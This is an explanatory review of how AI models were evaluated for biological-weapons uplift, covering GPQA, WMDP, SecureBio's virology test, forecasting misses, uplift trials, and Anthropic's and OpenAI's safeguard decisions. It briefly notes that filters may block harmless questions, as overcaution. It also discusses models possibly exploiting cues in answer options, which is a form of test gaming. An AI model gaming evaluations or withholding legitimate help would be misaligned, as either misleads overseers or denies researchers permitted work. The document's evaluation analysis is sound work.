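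Developers usually report scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 GPQA questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. The checkers' perfect score on this subset is therefore not a fair expert baseline.

GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA Diamond when the benchmark came out. In September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* announced that o1, a model trained to work through problems at length before answering, had exceeded PhD-level accuracy. According to Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*, o1 scored 78%, while OpenAI's own panel of experts scored just under 70%. It scored 93% in physics, so its average in biology and chemistry must have been below 78%, which makes the result weaker evidence that o1 outperformed biologists in particular.

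The jump still surprised people who followed the field. Andrew White, a chemist at the nonprofit FutureHouse, said observers had been disappointed by how little chatbots had improved at scientific tasks in the year and a half since GPT-4. He said o1 had changed this. By September 2026, the best score listed in Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* was 95.45%, and Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) had already called GPQA "clearly saturated".

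The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) measures knowledge closer to misuse. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced it in March 2024 with 4,157 multiple-choice questions on knowledge related to hazardous topics in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Specialists removed any questions they considered sensitive. The benchmark was also designed to test "unlearning", a way of removing selected knowledge from a trained model.

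Li and colleagues compared models' scores with the 25% expected from random guessing and gave no expert baseline. Two fairly small models that anyone could download scored 65.5% and 76.3% on the biology questions. Li and colleagues considered a low score more informative than a high one, as with other knowledge tests. They also tested the two models on 122 biology questions that they had withheld as too sensitive, and the scores were similar to those on the public set. This suggests that the public questions are a reasonable proxy for more hazardous knowledge, though they still test only knowledge.

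LAB-Bench, which FutureHouse released in 2024, is closer to everyday research. Its tasks include finding results in papers, reading figures and spotting errors in laboratory instructions. Each part has its own human baseline, so there is no single date on which models passed the whole benchmark. Three of its parts are among the public biology benchmarks that Ho and Berg found mostly saturated by mid-2025. Models therefore improved quickly on the question sets, but the published trials had tested older models.

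### The sceptical case

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, December 2024) reviewed the evidence and concluded that the language models then available did not pose an immediate biological risk. The US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology had reached a similar view in January 2024, reasoning that the models provided nothing beyond what was already on the internet.

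Peppin and colleagues compared four studies of language models: the MIT exercise, the RAND and OpenAI studies, and Anthropic's test of Claude 3. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" but gave neither the number of participants nor full statistical details. Peppin and colleagues wrote that every study with an internet comparison had found a non-significant increase in risk. This overstates the evidence, because their table lists the significance of Anthropic's result as unclear, and RAND's average difference was slightly negative. The three studies with an internet comparison were also not fully independent, because Gryphon Scientific was involved in all of them.

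They argued more broadly that anyone trying to cause harm would need materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information. No study had tested whether a chatbot's information helped with those later stages. They wanted researchers to examine every stage and to pay more attention to models built or trained specifically for biology.

A model's contribution can matter even when other obstacles keep the overall risk low. Suppose a project needs three independent things to go right, with chances of 20%, 5% and 5%, so that the overall chance is 0.05%. If a model raises the first chance to 40%, the overall chance doubles, though only to 0.1%. But if the model mostly helps people who could never manage the practical work, the increase could be close to zero. The trials of 2023 and 2024 could not distinguish these cases.

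The age of the models was a more serious problem for anyone using the review to predict what would come next. RAND tested models from summer 2023, and the standard GPT-4 in OpenAI's trial was a version from June 2023. By the time the review appeared, o1 had scored twice as high on GPQA Diamond as GPT-4 did when the benchmark was released. The review cited OpenAI's assessment that o1 could help experts with some planning but could not replace hands-on skill. No uplift trial of o1 had been published by then.

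Peppin and colleagues said that their findings did not support conclusions about future models, and that dismissing the possibility of risk would be irresponsible. Mouton and colleagues had not measured how far the models were from being useful for planning, and wrote that the task might be just beyond the models' reach or might always remain beyond it. Forecasters can't tell which is true from a single null result. They would need the same test repeated on successive models, with enough participants to show a trend.

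Later results showed that the evidence could quickly become outdated. Anthropic reported that within a year Claude had gone from below an expert baseline to comfortably above it on questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. In a 2025 RAND paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey argued that newer models could already guide motivated users. One response was to test models earlier. NIST reported that the British and American government institutes jointly evaluated an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, before its October release.

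But better scores did not resolve the sceptics' doubts about practical skill. To find out whether a model could help a novice do laboratory work, researchers had to test novices in a laboratory.

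## Early 2025: a virology test passed years ahead of forecast

Laboratory trials with novices take a long time to organise, so SecureBio used a quicker test of whether models could give the advice an experienced colleague would when an experiment fails. It published the Virology Capabilities Test in April 2025 with the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. OpenAI's newest model at the time, o3, scored about twice as high as specialists and matched the best of five teams of virologists. Most of the experts and superforecasters surveyed shortly before had not expected a model to do this until after 2030.

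### How SecureBio built the test

SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes how the organisation tried to measure tacit knowledge, such as how to interpret an ambiguous result by eye. Each question describes a laboratory situation, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what the researcher should do next. The questions cover methods with dual-use potential and closely related methods. SecureBio left out general molecular and cell biology, and a small amount of virology that it judged too hazardous.

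To write the questions, SecureBio recruited virologists with at least a year of graduate-level research experience; they averaged almost six years. It found many of them at the annual meeting of the American Society of Virology. In all, 68 specialists submitted more than 500 questions drawn from their own laboratory work. Other specialists reviewed and edited each question in a double-blind process. SecureBio also removed any question that non-experts could answer with a web search. That left 322 questions, of which 221 include an image and the rest are text only.

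The web-search filter also makes the test harder for specialists, whose internet access helps them less when a search engine can't find the answer. It may have less effect on a model that has already absorbed relevant information from many scattered documents.

SecureBio can present the same questions in several formats. For its main results it used multiple-response, in which the test-taker must select all the correct statements from a list, and no others, to get any credit. Five statements allow 32 combinations, so a random guess would be right about 3% of the time, compared with 25% on an ordinary question with four options. Ho and Berg note that models did worse in this format than with either ordinary multiple choice or open-ended answers.

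### The results

The specialists who provided the human baseline averaged 22.1%. They could use the internet, and each answered questions on the methods they had named as their strongest. They had not written or reviewed any of these questions, according to *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), a commentary by Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott in AI Frontiers.

o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test. Since each specialist answered only part of it, comparing these two averages mixes different sets of questions. SecureBio therefore also compared o3 with each specialist on the questions that the specialist had answered, and o3 beat 94% of them. The table gives the same comparison for other models. Reasoning models, like o1, work through a problem at length before answering.

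| Model | Reasoning model? | Share of specialists it beat |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 53% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | No | 67% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | No | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 81% |
| o1 | Yes | 89% |
| o3 | Yes | 94% |

The strict scoring rule makes o3's lead look larger than it would if each statement counted separately. Suppose every question had five statements and errors were independent. A specialist who judged 74% of the statements correctly would score about 22%, and a model that judged 85% correctly would score about 44%, so an advantage of 11 percentage points on each statement could double the score. "Twice as good as a virologist" therefore misleadingly describes the result. There is still a good argument for the strict rule, because even one wrong judgment can waste weeks for someone with a failed experiment.

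Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025 on eight benchmarks in molecular biology, genetics, virology and related subjects. Justen ran each benchmark ten times, which matters because a model's answer to the same question can vary. The best score on the text-only part of the virology test rose more than fourfold over the period. The scoring rule affects this figure too. If each question had five independent statements, all of which must be judged correctly, a model's score would rise from 10% to 40% when its share of correct judgments rose from 63% to 83%.

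Several models also matched or exceeded experts on other hard benchmarks, including the biology questions in GPQA and WMDP and one part of LAB-Bench. Scores on some of the easier question sets had levelled off well below 100%, which Justen took as a sign of saturation and of errors in the benchmarks. The virology result was therefore part of a broad improvement in biology, and a forecaster who had followed the other benchmarks would have had some warning.

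### The forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. The experts included heads of leading molecular biology laboratories, biosecurity researchers at think tanks and people who had attended workshops on AI and biosecurity. Most of the experts had a doctorate, and 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. The institute chose the superforecasters for their results in geopolitical forecasting tournaments.

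Respondents estimated when models would reach each of several capabilities. One was outperforming the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which the median expert thought would substantially raise the risk of a human-caused epidemic. In the full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median respondent did not expect this until after 2030. o3 reached that level by April 2025, roughly five years or more ahead of forecast. The institute thought it likely that models had also reached a second listed capability, strong performance on long-form questions about biological risk.

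The survey ran in the months before o3's result, since the institute says models reached some of the capabilities "in the months after" the survey. According to Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements*, the grant-maker recommended $37,000 in March 2025 for SecureBio to measure how experts working together did on the test. The institute had decided on the team comparison because of what survey respondents told it about risk. If the grant paid for that comparison, as seems likely, the institute must have had the main survey results by March.

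SecureBio had not yet published the test when the survey took place, so respondents could not look up models' scores. Unless the institute or SecureBio gave them unpublished figures, they had to estimate from a description of the test and their general impression of what models could do. If the institute measured the five teams' performance only after the survey, respondents also had to estimate how soon models would reach a standard that nobody had yet measured.

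The standard was higher than a typical virologist's score. Team members can pool their knowledge and correct each other's mistakes, and the best of five teams usually scores well above the average team. For example, if team scores had a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the best of five would average about 6 points above the mean.

Forecasters predicted when a model would outperform the best team, while the institute reports that o3 could "match" it, and strictly, a tie would not count. This could affect how the forecasts are scored, but models were improving so quickly that it can't account for an error of five years.

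Most experts thought that the capabilities on the list would probably arrive between 2030 and 2040, so even the earlier of the typical forecasts were too late. Each expert's surprise in bits depends on how much probability they gave to a much earlier date, which that range doesn't show. Suppose someone's median forecast was six years away, and they thought the event had the same chance of happening in each month until it did. They would have given it about a 4% chance of happening within four months, so their surprise would be 4.7 bits. Someone with the same median who thought that models still needed several years of development would have given it a much lower chance and been more surprised.

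### Why forecasters expected it later

In 2022, forecasters could look up the best score on MATH, but they underestimated how fast it would rise. The virology forecasts were probably also wrong about how well models already performed. Models had been outperforming most individual virologists for about a year before SecureBio published its results, and the discovery surprised SecureBio too.

The first model to beat the median specialist was Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024. Developers often update a model without changing its name, so the version SecureBio tested may have been somewhat newer. Chow reports in TIME (*AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*) that the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 26.9% and the October version 33.6%. Even the earlier score was above the specialists' average, although the model answered the whole test and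 each specialist only a part. Publicly available models could therefore very likely outscore a typical virologist by the middle of 2024.

Chow reports that the researchers had sent their results to the major AI companies months before publication, and that xAI acknowledged the paper in a risk management document in February 2025. As with GPT-4's MMLU score in 2022, only a few people had the information that would have improved the forecasts.

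Late measurement explains why forecasters could be so wrong about where models stood, but it doesn't fully explain their error about when a model would match the teams. Matching the best of five teams is much harder than beating a typical individual, and o3 was new when it did so. An earlier model might have done it too, since o1 had already beaten 89% of individual specialists. If one had, respondents were giving dates in the 2030s for something that had already happened, and if o3 was the first, the event was only months away. Either way, anyone who knew that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had beaten 75% of specialists in October 2024 would have found it hard to justify a date after 2030.

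Many biologists may also have had an outdated impression of chatbots. After the benchmark was complete, SecureBio asked some of the virologists who had taken part whether a model that performed as well as they did would make them more productive. Almost all expected large gains, but all said they did not currently use language models in their work. People who had last tried a chatbot in 2023 would have remembered one that was much worse at science.

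But these virologists were not necessarily the people who answered the institute's survey. Some of the survey's experts had attended workshops on AI and biosecurity, and probably knew more about recent models than most virologists did. Unfamiliarity with recent models also can't explain SecureBio's surprise, since its staff's job is to test them.

AI Frontiers argues that nobody should have been surprised, because models had been improving in every scientific subject tested and there was no reason to expect virology to be an exception. This is easier to say in hindsight, but there was earlier evidence for it in September 2024, when o1 outscored OpenAI's own panel of experts on GPQA Diamond. A forecaster who expected virology to follow would have predicted a date within a year or two. Those who predicted a date in the 2030s must have thought that laboratory troubleshooting, or teams of experts,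 differed in some way.

Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overtook individual virologists without extended reasoning, so SecureBio rejects the arrival of reasoning models as an explanation for how models first did so. Chow also reports that a preview of GPT-4.5, another model without extended reasoning, beat GPT-4o by almost 10 percentage points. Ordinary improvements were raising scores quickly, which weakens the excuse that forecasters could not have foreseen reasoning models.

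Reasoning probably mattered more for the comparison with teams. The three reasoning models in the table beat between 81% and 94% of specialists, and the other three beat between 53% and 75%. The reasoning models were also mostly newer, so reasoning can't account for their whole lead. Justen's results are a somewhat better test. Asking a model to write out its reasoning worked about as well as asking for an answer directly, but the extended reasoning features in o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually improved scores. Reasoning may have made the team result come earlier, perhaps by a year or more, but it can't explain why people who answered the survey after o1's release still didn't expect that result until the 2030s.

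The evidence better supports the explanation that forecasters misjudged tacit knowledge. Seth Donoughe of SecureBio told TIME that, before the test, it was unclear whether models could give practical help that depended on reading images or on information that experienced colleagues pass on in person. If such knowledge had never been written down, models that learn mostly from text would have had little chance to acquire it. A forecaster who believed it was unwritten could reasonably have expected models to master textbook biology early and troubleshooting much later.

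SecureBio's explanation for the models' success is that much of this knowledge, though tacit for any one virologist, had been written down across the field, in more papers, patents and online forums than one person could read. A virologist spends many years learning the problems of a few techniques and asks colleagues about the rest, whereas a model can draw on what hundreds of specialists have written.

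The way SecureBio set the correct answers also favoured this kind of breadth. Each answer represents a consensus among a few virologists, so scoring well depends on predicting what several experts would agree on. Individual specialists were worse at this than SecureBio had expected, and models were better. SecureBio compares the models' performance to "the wisdom of the crowd", the tendency of many people's combined judgment to be more accurate than most individuals' judgment. It offers this as an interpretation and has not confirmed it by experiment.

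The low human scores suggest that respondents may also have missed because they overestimated how well top virologists would do on the test. If they expected the best team to score 80%, a date in the 2030s would have been less unreasonable than it now looks. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored only 52.0% when SecureBio tested it in April 2026, so a target of 80% would have remained out of reach for at least another year.

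The dates alone can't show how much each of these mistakes contributed. An institute could find out by giving half of its respondents the current scores of models and specialists, then comparing the two halves' forecasts. Much earlier forecasts from the informed half would mean that missing information was the main problem, while similar forecasts would mean that respondents must have expected slow progress. On the existing evidence, most of the error probably came from misjudging the starting point, because models were already so close to the target.

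### How fair was the comparison with virologists?

A human baseline can be too low because the participants lacked time or, as Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen had seen in another study, did not try hard enough. Even mild carelessness would sharply lower scores on the virology test, because specialists must judge every statement in a question correctly to get credit. If lack of effort reduced a specialist's accuracy on individual statements from 80% to 74%, the score on questions with five independent statements would fall from 33% to 22%.

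SecureBio also tried to favor the specialists by asking them only about their strongest subjects, while the models had to answer questions from the whole field. That gives the specialists an advantage in knowledge, but it can't make up for a lack of motivation. The comparison with teams addresses that problem better. Open Philanthropy funded the work because it considered teams of experts a more informative comparison than individuals. A colleague can catch a careless error, and choosing the best of five teams makes it less likely that one unmotivated group set the standard. o3 still matched the best team. SecureBio took part in this comparison as well as writing the test, so it was not an independent check.

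Each specialist may also have answered too few questions for a reliable score, but this is more likely to have hidden some of o3's lead than to have created it. On 20 questions, for example, the score of a specialist with a true ability of 22% would have a standard error of about 9 percentage points. Such random errors make some specialists look better than they are and others worse, which tends to pull a strong model's ranking towards the middle.

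OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports results on a different set of 350 virology troubleshooting questions from SecureBio, which models had not seen in training. Humans averaged 40% on these, compared with 22.1% on the published test. The two figures are not directly comparable, since a change in the questions, participants or scoring could account for the difference. But every model OpenAI tested scored above 40%, and o3 again did best. The finding that models outscore specialists therefore doesn't depend on a human score as low as 22%.

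Some answers in the test's answer key may be wrong. SecureBio noticed that models consistently disagreed with the experts' answer in a few cases, and it began to consider how to measure progress once experts are no longer a reliable standard. Ho and Berg describe the questions as so specialised that they approach the limits of what experts agree on. A specialist who scores badly may sometimes have had a reasonable minority opinion. Errors in the key would also limit models' scores, but Ho and Berg thought it implausible that half of the answers were wrong. They therefore disagreed with Anthropic's description of the test as saturated in 2025, when the best score was still 43.8%.

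### Could models exploit the answer options?

Language models can sometimes answer a multiple-choice question without seeing the question, for example because the correct option is longer or more carefully worded than the others, or because the wrong options resemble each other. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of ways to keep hazardous knowledge out of models, found that this was a serious problem in the biology part of WMDP. Three models saw only the answer options, and all three chose correctly on 405 questions, or 31.81% of the total. If each had guessed independently with a 25% chance of success, all three would have been right on fewer than 2%. The researchers removed these questions to make a more robust version of the test.

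Such a success does not always mean the test is flawed. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding faults in multiple-choice tests, also asks the model to guess the missing question. A model that picks the right option and works out the question has probably used real knowledge of the subject. If it picks the right option but guesses a completely different question, the options contain a shortcut. This distinction would matter for the virology test, because a knowledgeable reader could infer a good deal about an experiment from a list of detailed statements about it.

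The format of the virology test gives some protection against shortcuts. A model has to judge every statement rather than pick the most plausible one, and one mistake makes the whole answer wrong. Clues in the wording could still help it judge several statements at once. The best evidence against shortcuts comes from the open-ended version, which has no options to exploit. Ho and Berg report that models scored higher on it than on the multiple-response version. If the models had relied mainly on clues in the options, they should have scored lower. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a grader who accepts partly correct answers can also raise open-ended scores, and SecureBio measured its human baseline only in the multiple-response format.

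A more direct check would be to show models only the answer statements, as *Deep Ignorance* did with WMDP, and then rescore models and specialists without the questions the models got right that way. If the models' scores fell sharply while the specialists' stayed about the same, the removed questions probably gave models an unfair advantage. SecureBio was still testing new models on all 322 questions in April 2026.

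### Advice and practice

Even a perfectly fair test of this kind measures only how well a model advises someone who has already noticed the problem. SecureBio accepts that asking a good troubleshooting question takes some expertise, but argues that tutorials, manuals and the models themselves can help a beginner reach the point where an experiment fails. It adds that the test covers the problems on which virologists think people are most likely to fail without experienced help. That is a reasonable argument for choosing these questions, but it assumes that beginners can get that far and then describe the failure accurately.

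AI Frontiers goes further and treats the results as evidence that widely available models already help anyone working with viruses overcome practical problems. The test can't establish this because no beginners took part.

Some skills can't be conveyed in writing. Ho and Berg distinguish somatic tacit knowledge, which people learn with their hands, from other knowledge that is hard to put into words. The virology test covers only the second kind. Ho and Berg think sceptics may overrate the first, since virologists do not seem to consider it much more important than other obstacles. They also argue that the results should at least somewhat change the mind of anyone who saw tacit knowledge in general as the main barrier. Forecasters who expected troubleshooting advice to remain a human skill until the 2030s were wrong, but they could still have been right about manual skill.

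SecureBio's staff have tried to connect benchmark performance to real-world risk. In a talk, *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, Cai (2025) reported that the team had checked model-written laboratory procedures by carrying them out. Success shows that the instructions work for the people who followed them, but a novice might not manage the same steps. *SecureBio AI*, the organisation's February 2026 review of the previous year (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026), still called it an open question how benchmark performance translates into real-world risk.

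## Mid to late 2025: company risk thresholds and government test results

Developers had to decide how strongly to safeguard each new model even though nobody knew how benchmark scores translated into real-world risk. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each applied stronger safeguards to a model because of what it might do in biology, though neither had shown that its model could help a novice cause serious harm. Forecasters had given OpenAI's decision only a 30% chance. In December, UK AISI published two years of test results, in which models scored well above its expert baselines.

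### How test results become a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, sets two capability thresholds for biology and chemistry. A model has "High" capability if it gives novices with a basic relevant technical background meaningful help that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. "Critical" capability includes enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing a High model, and even while developing a Critical one.

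OpenAI can't measure these abilities directly, so before a release it runs automated tests as substitutes. For each test, it chooses in advance a score that would suggest the model may have reached the threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, which can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed the threshold, or ask for slower work such as laboratory studies or outside evaluations. The committee then makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides. Test scores alone don't settle the decision, because the framework also calls for "holistic judgment".

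OpenAI measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021, whereas the uplift trials of 2023 and 2024 used the internet of their own time. A fixed baseline can catch help that builds up gradually over many releases, which OpenAI could miss if it compared each model only with the one before. But with a fixed baseline, a model could also qualify as High while adding little to what people can already get elsewhere.

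Anthropic's policy requires stronger safeguards if a model reaches a threshold or if the company has not yet determined that the model is sufficiently far below it. The relevant threshold in 2025 was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Ho and Berg considered this threshold similar to OpenAI's High threshold and Google DeepMind's equivalent.

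"We cannot rule out that the model has this ability" is a much weaker finding than "the model has this ability". Suppose two companies have the same evidence, and it suggests a 20% chance that a model has passed a threshold. A company that acts only when it has good evidence of the ability would do nothing, while one that acts unless it is 95% sure the model is below the threshold would have to add safeguards.

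A developer can also conclude that it "cannot rule out" an ability because its tests have become too easy. Once models score near a test's ceiling, the developer can no longer cite low scores as evidence against the ability, whether or not the models could help a novice in practice.

### Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). All its earlier models had used the less demanding ASL-2. ASL-3 included filters that block a narrow class of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) information in real time and more than 100 security controls to protect the model from theft. Anthropic said it had not determined whether the model needed these protections. It later explained that, because test results had improved, it could no longer confidently rule out uplift to people with basic scientific training.

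Part of the evidence came from a trial in which people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of eight to ten participants had up to two days. One group had only basic internet resources, while the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

*Claude 4*, a technical primer that summarises Anthropic's results, reports that the internet group averaged 25% and the Claude Opus 4 group 63%, each with a margin of 13 percentage points. The uplift of 2.53 times was below the 2.8 times that Anthropic had set as the limit of acceptable risk, but Anthropic considered it too close to the limit to rule out the need for ASL-3. Claude Sonnet 4, released at the same time, produced an uplift of 1.70 times.

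The uncertainty in the two averages matters more than the small gap between 2.53 and 2.8. If the true average was between 12% and 38% for the internet group and between 50% and 76% for the Claude group, the uplift could have been anywhere from 1.3 to 6.3 times. A trial this small could not show whether the model was safely below the limit or above it.

Anthropic also said that a fivefold uplift would be a sign of significant additional risk. Ho and Berg found this puzzling, since five times the internet group's 25% would be 125%. That would be impossible if scores were capped at 100%, and Anthropic had not said whether they were.

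Other results were mixed. The Stack reported that the experts who tested Claude Opus 4 saw substantially more risk in some parts of the process. But both new models made critical errors that would have stopped many people from succeeding in practice. On automated computational biology tasks, Claude Opus 4 did about as well as Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had released under ASL-2 in February.

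Anthropic's preparations also affected the timing, so the date of the decision can't be read as the date when Claude became able to help novices make weapons. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company began putting the measures in place because it expected one of its next models to be at greater risk of reaching the threshold. Anthropic wanted to test and improve the measures before they became necessary, and said it might remove or adjust them if further tests showed that Claude Opus 4 was below the threshold.

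### Did the tests justify precaution?

In a June 2025 review for Epoch AI, Ho and Berg asked whether developers' tests could support a decision like this. Of the eight companies they looked at, four (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had not published whether they had tested their models for biological risk. Anthropic reported ten biological evaluations for Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI reported four for o3 and o4-mini.

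Automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Models had saturated most of the public ones, though not the Virology Capabilities Test. Developers described their private tests so briefly that Ho and Berg could rarely tell what the tests measured. Private tests were also rarely run on other companies' models. For example, Ho and Berg thought OpenAI's o4-mini was broadly as capable as Claude Opus 4, but nobody outside the companies could say how o4-mini would have done in Anthropic's planning trial.

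Physical obstacles, including the need for hands-on skill, went largely untested. Sceptics also point out that a suitable laboratory is expensive and hard to set up without attracting attention. Ho and Berg replied that many people already have access to such facilities and that some attackers might not need them. They considered both objections valid but were unsure how much weight to give them. The only current uplift trial that any of these companies had reported was Anthropic's written exercise.

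Ho and Berg concluded that the tests were not strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. They still thought Anthropic was "largely justified" in taking precautions, because the tests covered a good part of the process and the results made the risk plausible.

This is a reasonable conclusion when the possible harm is very large and the safeguards impose a fairly small burden. But the same reasoning could keep safeguards in place indefinitely, since no written test can rule out the risk once models do well on all of them. The burden falls partly on legitimate researchers. Anthropic acknowledged that its filters might occasionally block harmless questions. OpenAI said in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that it would train models to withhold detailed laboratory troubleshooting advice from the general public, although this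 advice is part of the help that virologists said would make them more productive. Laboratory trials, which OpenAI said it was investing in, could show whether the precautions justify this burden.

### OpenAI's first "High" model

OpenAI's publications show that ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web, run code and carry out multi-step tasks, was the first model the company treated as High in biology. On June 18, 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected upcoming models to reach the High threshold but o3 was below it. On July 17 it released ChatGPT agent and treated it as High. When OpenAI later released GPT-5, it wrote that it was treating the version that reasons at length as High "similarly to ChatGPT agent".

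OpenAI said in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The model's test results were mostly similar to those of earlier models.

| Test | ChatGPT agent | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 350 virology troubleshooting questions | No better than earlier models | Above the human average of 40% |
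| 108 questions about faulty laboratory instructions | Best of the models tested | Below the median expert's 42% |
| Private test of tacit knowledge | Above 63%, the mark of an expert at the 80th percentile | Below the experts' consensus score of 80% |
| Ten biology questions that depend on searching the literature | 4 correct | o3 averaged 1.5 |

The last row shows the clearest improvement, but SecureBio had chosen questions that o3 usually got wrong and that web searches could help with. SecureBio also gave ChatGPT agent 15 questions from the Virology Capabilities Test that o3 usually failed, and the agent failed them too.

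Web access makes such scores harder to interpret because a model might find the answers online instead of working them out. OpenAI had reported that o3 scored 43% on the questions about faulty instructions, just above the median expert. After OpenAI did more to remove this kind of contamination, o3's score fell below the median expert's.

Seven outside specialists each spent three to five hours with a version of ChatGPT agent that did not refuse requests. They thought it could greatly help graduate students and researchers from other fields who already had laboratory experience, but that an inexperienced user would still need practical skill and judgment. They also found errors that could set even a somewhat experienced person back by months.

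OpenAI's earlier models had already been close to the threshold, and its case for precaution was that small improvements could add up to take a model across it without any one of them looking important. If ability grows gradually, waiting for a release with an obvious jump could mean never acting. But any date chosen on these grounds is somewhat arbitrary, and OpenAI could also have defended treating o3 as High in April or waiting for GPT-5.

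Some press coverage lost this distinction. Fortune (2025) reported that the classification meant the model could provide meaningful assistance to novices, which OpenAI had said it could not establish. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* quoted OpenAI's caveat. OpenAI's commitments were the same in either case. It could no longer argue that its models were safe to release because they lacked the dangerous ability, and had to show that its safeguards worked.

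### What forecasters expected in 2025

The forecasting record comes from a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains and demonstrates AI. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) covers 421 people who responded between November 30, 2024 and January 20, 2025. AI Digest recruited them mainly through social media and its mailing list, so they were not a representative group of experts. According to Epoch AI, 73% reported professional or academic experience in AI, mostly of five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

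These fairly optimistic forecasters did well on several benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Best score given to respondents | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60, then 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
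| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

The FrontierMath forecast looks almost perfect partly because OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, raising the best known score from 2% to 24%. The median forecast among people who answered before the announcement was out of date by the end of December 2024. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that 275 of the 413 people on the final leaderboard answered after the announcement. The combined median of 40% therefore came largely from people who had just seen most of the year's improvement.

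Forecasters of Cybench scores started from a baseline that was too low. The survey gave 35% as the best score, but its organisers didn't know that the US government's AI institute had already measured 45% with o1. Epoch AI also found that some respondents had not extended the existing trend, and that many expected developers to avoid reporting high scores on a test of hacking skill.

Respondents also estimated the probability that OpenAI would report by the end of 2025 that a model had reached High or above on CBRN risk before any safeguards were applied. Their median estimate was 30%. AI Digest eventually counted the answer as yes, so the median forecast had a surprise of about 1.7 bits, much less than the virology forecasters' likely surprise.

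The question was not straightforward to resolve. When respondents answered, OpenAI's definition of High included helping someone with basic training create a CBRN threat. In April 2025, the company replaced the CBRN category with one for biology and chemistry, moved nuclear and radiological risks elsewhere, and introduced the comparison with 2021 tools. In May, Binksmith and colleagues expected to mark the question as ambiguous because of these changes. If they had, they would have dropped the forecast from the record instead of counting it as a miss. A strict reader could also object that treating a model as High to be safe is different from reporting that it is High.

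Epoch AI thinks respondents mainly underestimated how much models could help non-experts. It wrote that GPT-5.2 seemed to have met the old definition. Respondents may also have expected OpenAI to avoid declaring a higher risk level, but Epoch AI gives this explanation less weight because such an expectation should have affected their forecasts about other risks too.

That comparison is weaker than it looks. The survey questions on cybersecurity and on models' ability to act independently were about a rise from Low to Medium, which respondents gave a 60% and a 65% chance respectively. A rise to High required OpenAI to apply safeguards, so respondents could reasonably have expected the company to be much more reluctant to take that step. The only other question about a rise to High concerned persuasion, and the median forecast was 40%. OpenAI dropped that category, so the forecast can't be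 checked.

Forecasting a company's announcement means forecasting both what its model will be able to do and how the company will judge that ability. Suppose someone thought there was a 60% chance that OpenAI's tests would bring a model close to the threshold in 2025, and a 50% chance that OpenAI would then treat it as High, for an overall forecast of 30%. The announcement alone can't show whether the 60% was too low, the 50% was too low, or neither was.

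OpenAI's documents suggest that the surprise was more about the company's judgement than about its models' ability. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High and kept o3 below that threshold, although ChatGPT agent was only slightly better on most of the biology tests. Ability still mattered, because OpenAI would probably not have treated ChatGPT agent as High if its models had not improved since o1. A few weeks after the survey closed, OpenAI wrote that its models were already "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices. But showing that forecasters had underestimated this help would require comparing novices' measured performance with a forecast of it, and the survey did not ask for one.

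### The UK institute's results

The December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* from UK AISI, which was not making a release decision, covers many developers' systems without naming them in its charts. On UK AISI's private biology questions, models in 2022 scored about 40% below the expert baseline. The best models passed the baseline in early 2024 and were about 60% above it by 2025. Chemistry scores were lower relative to experts but were catching up.

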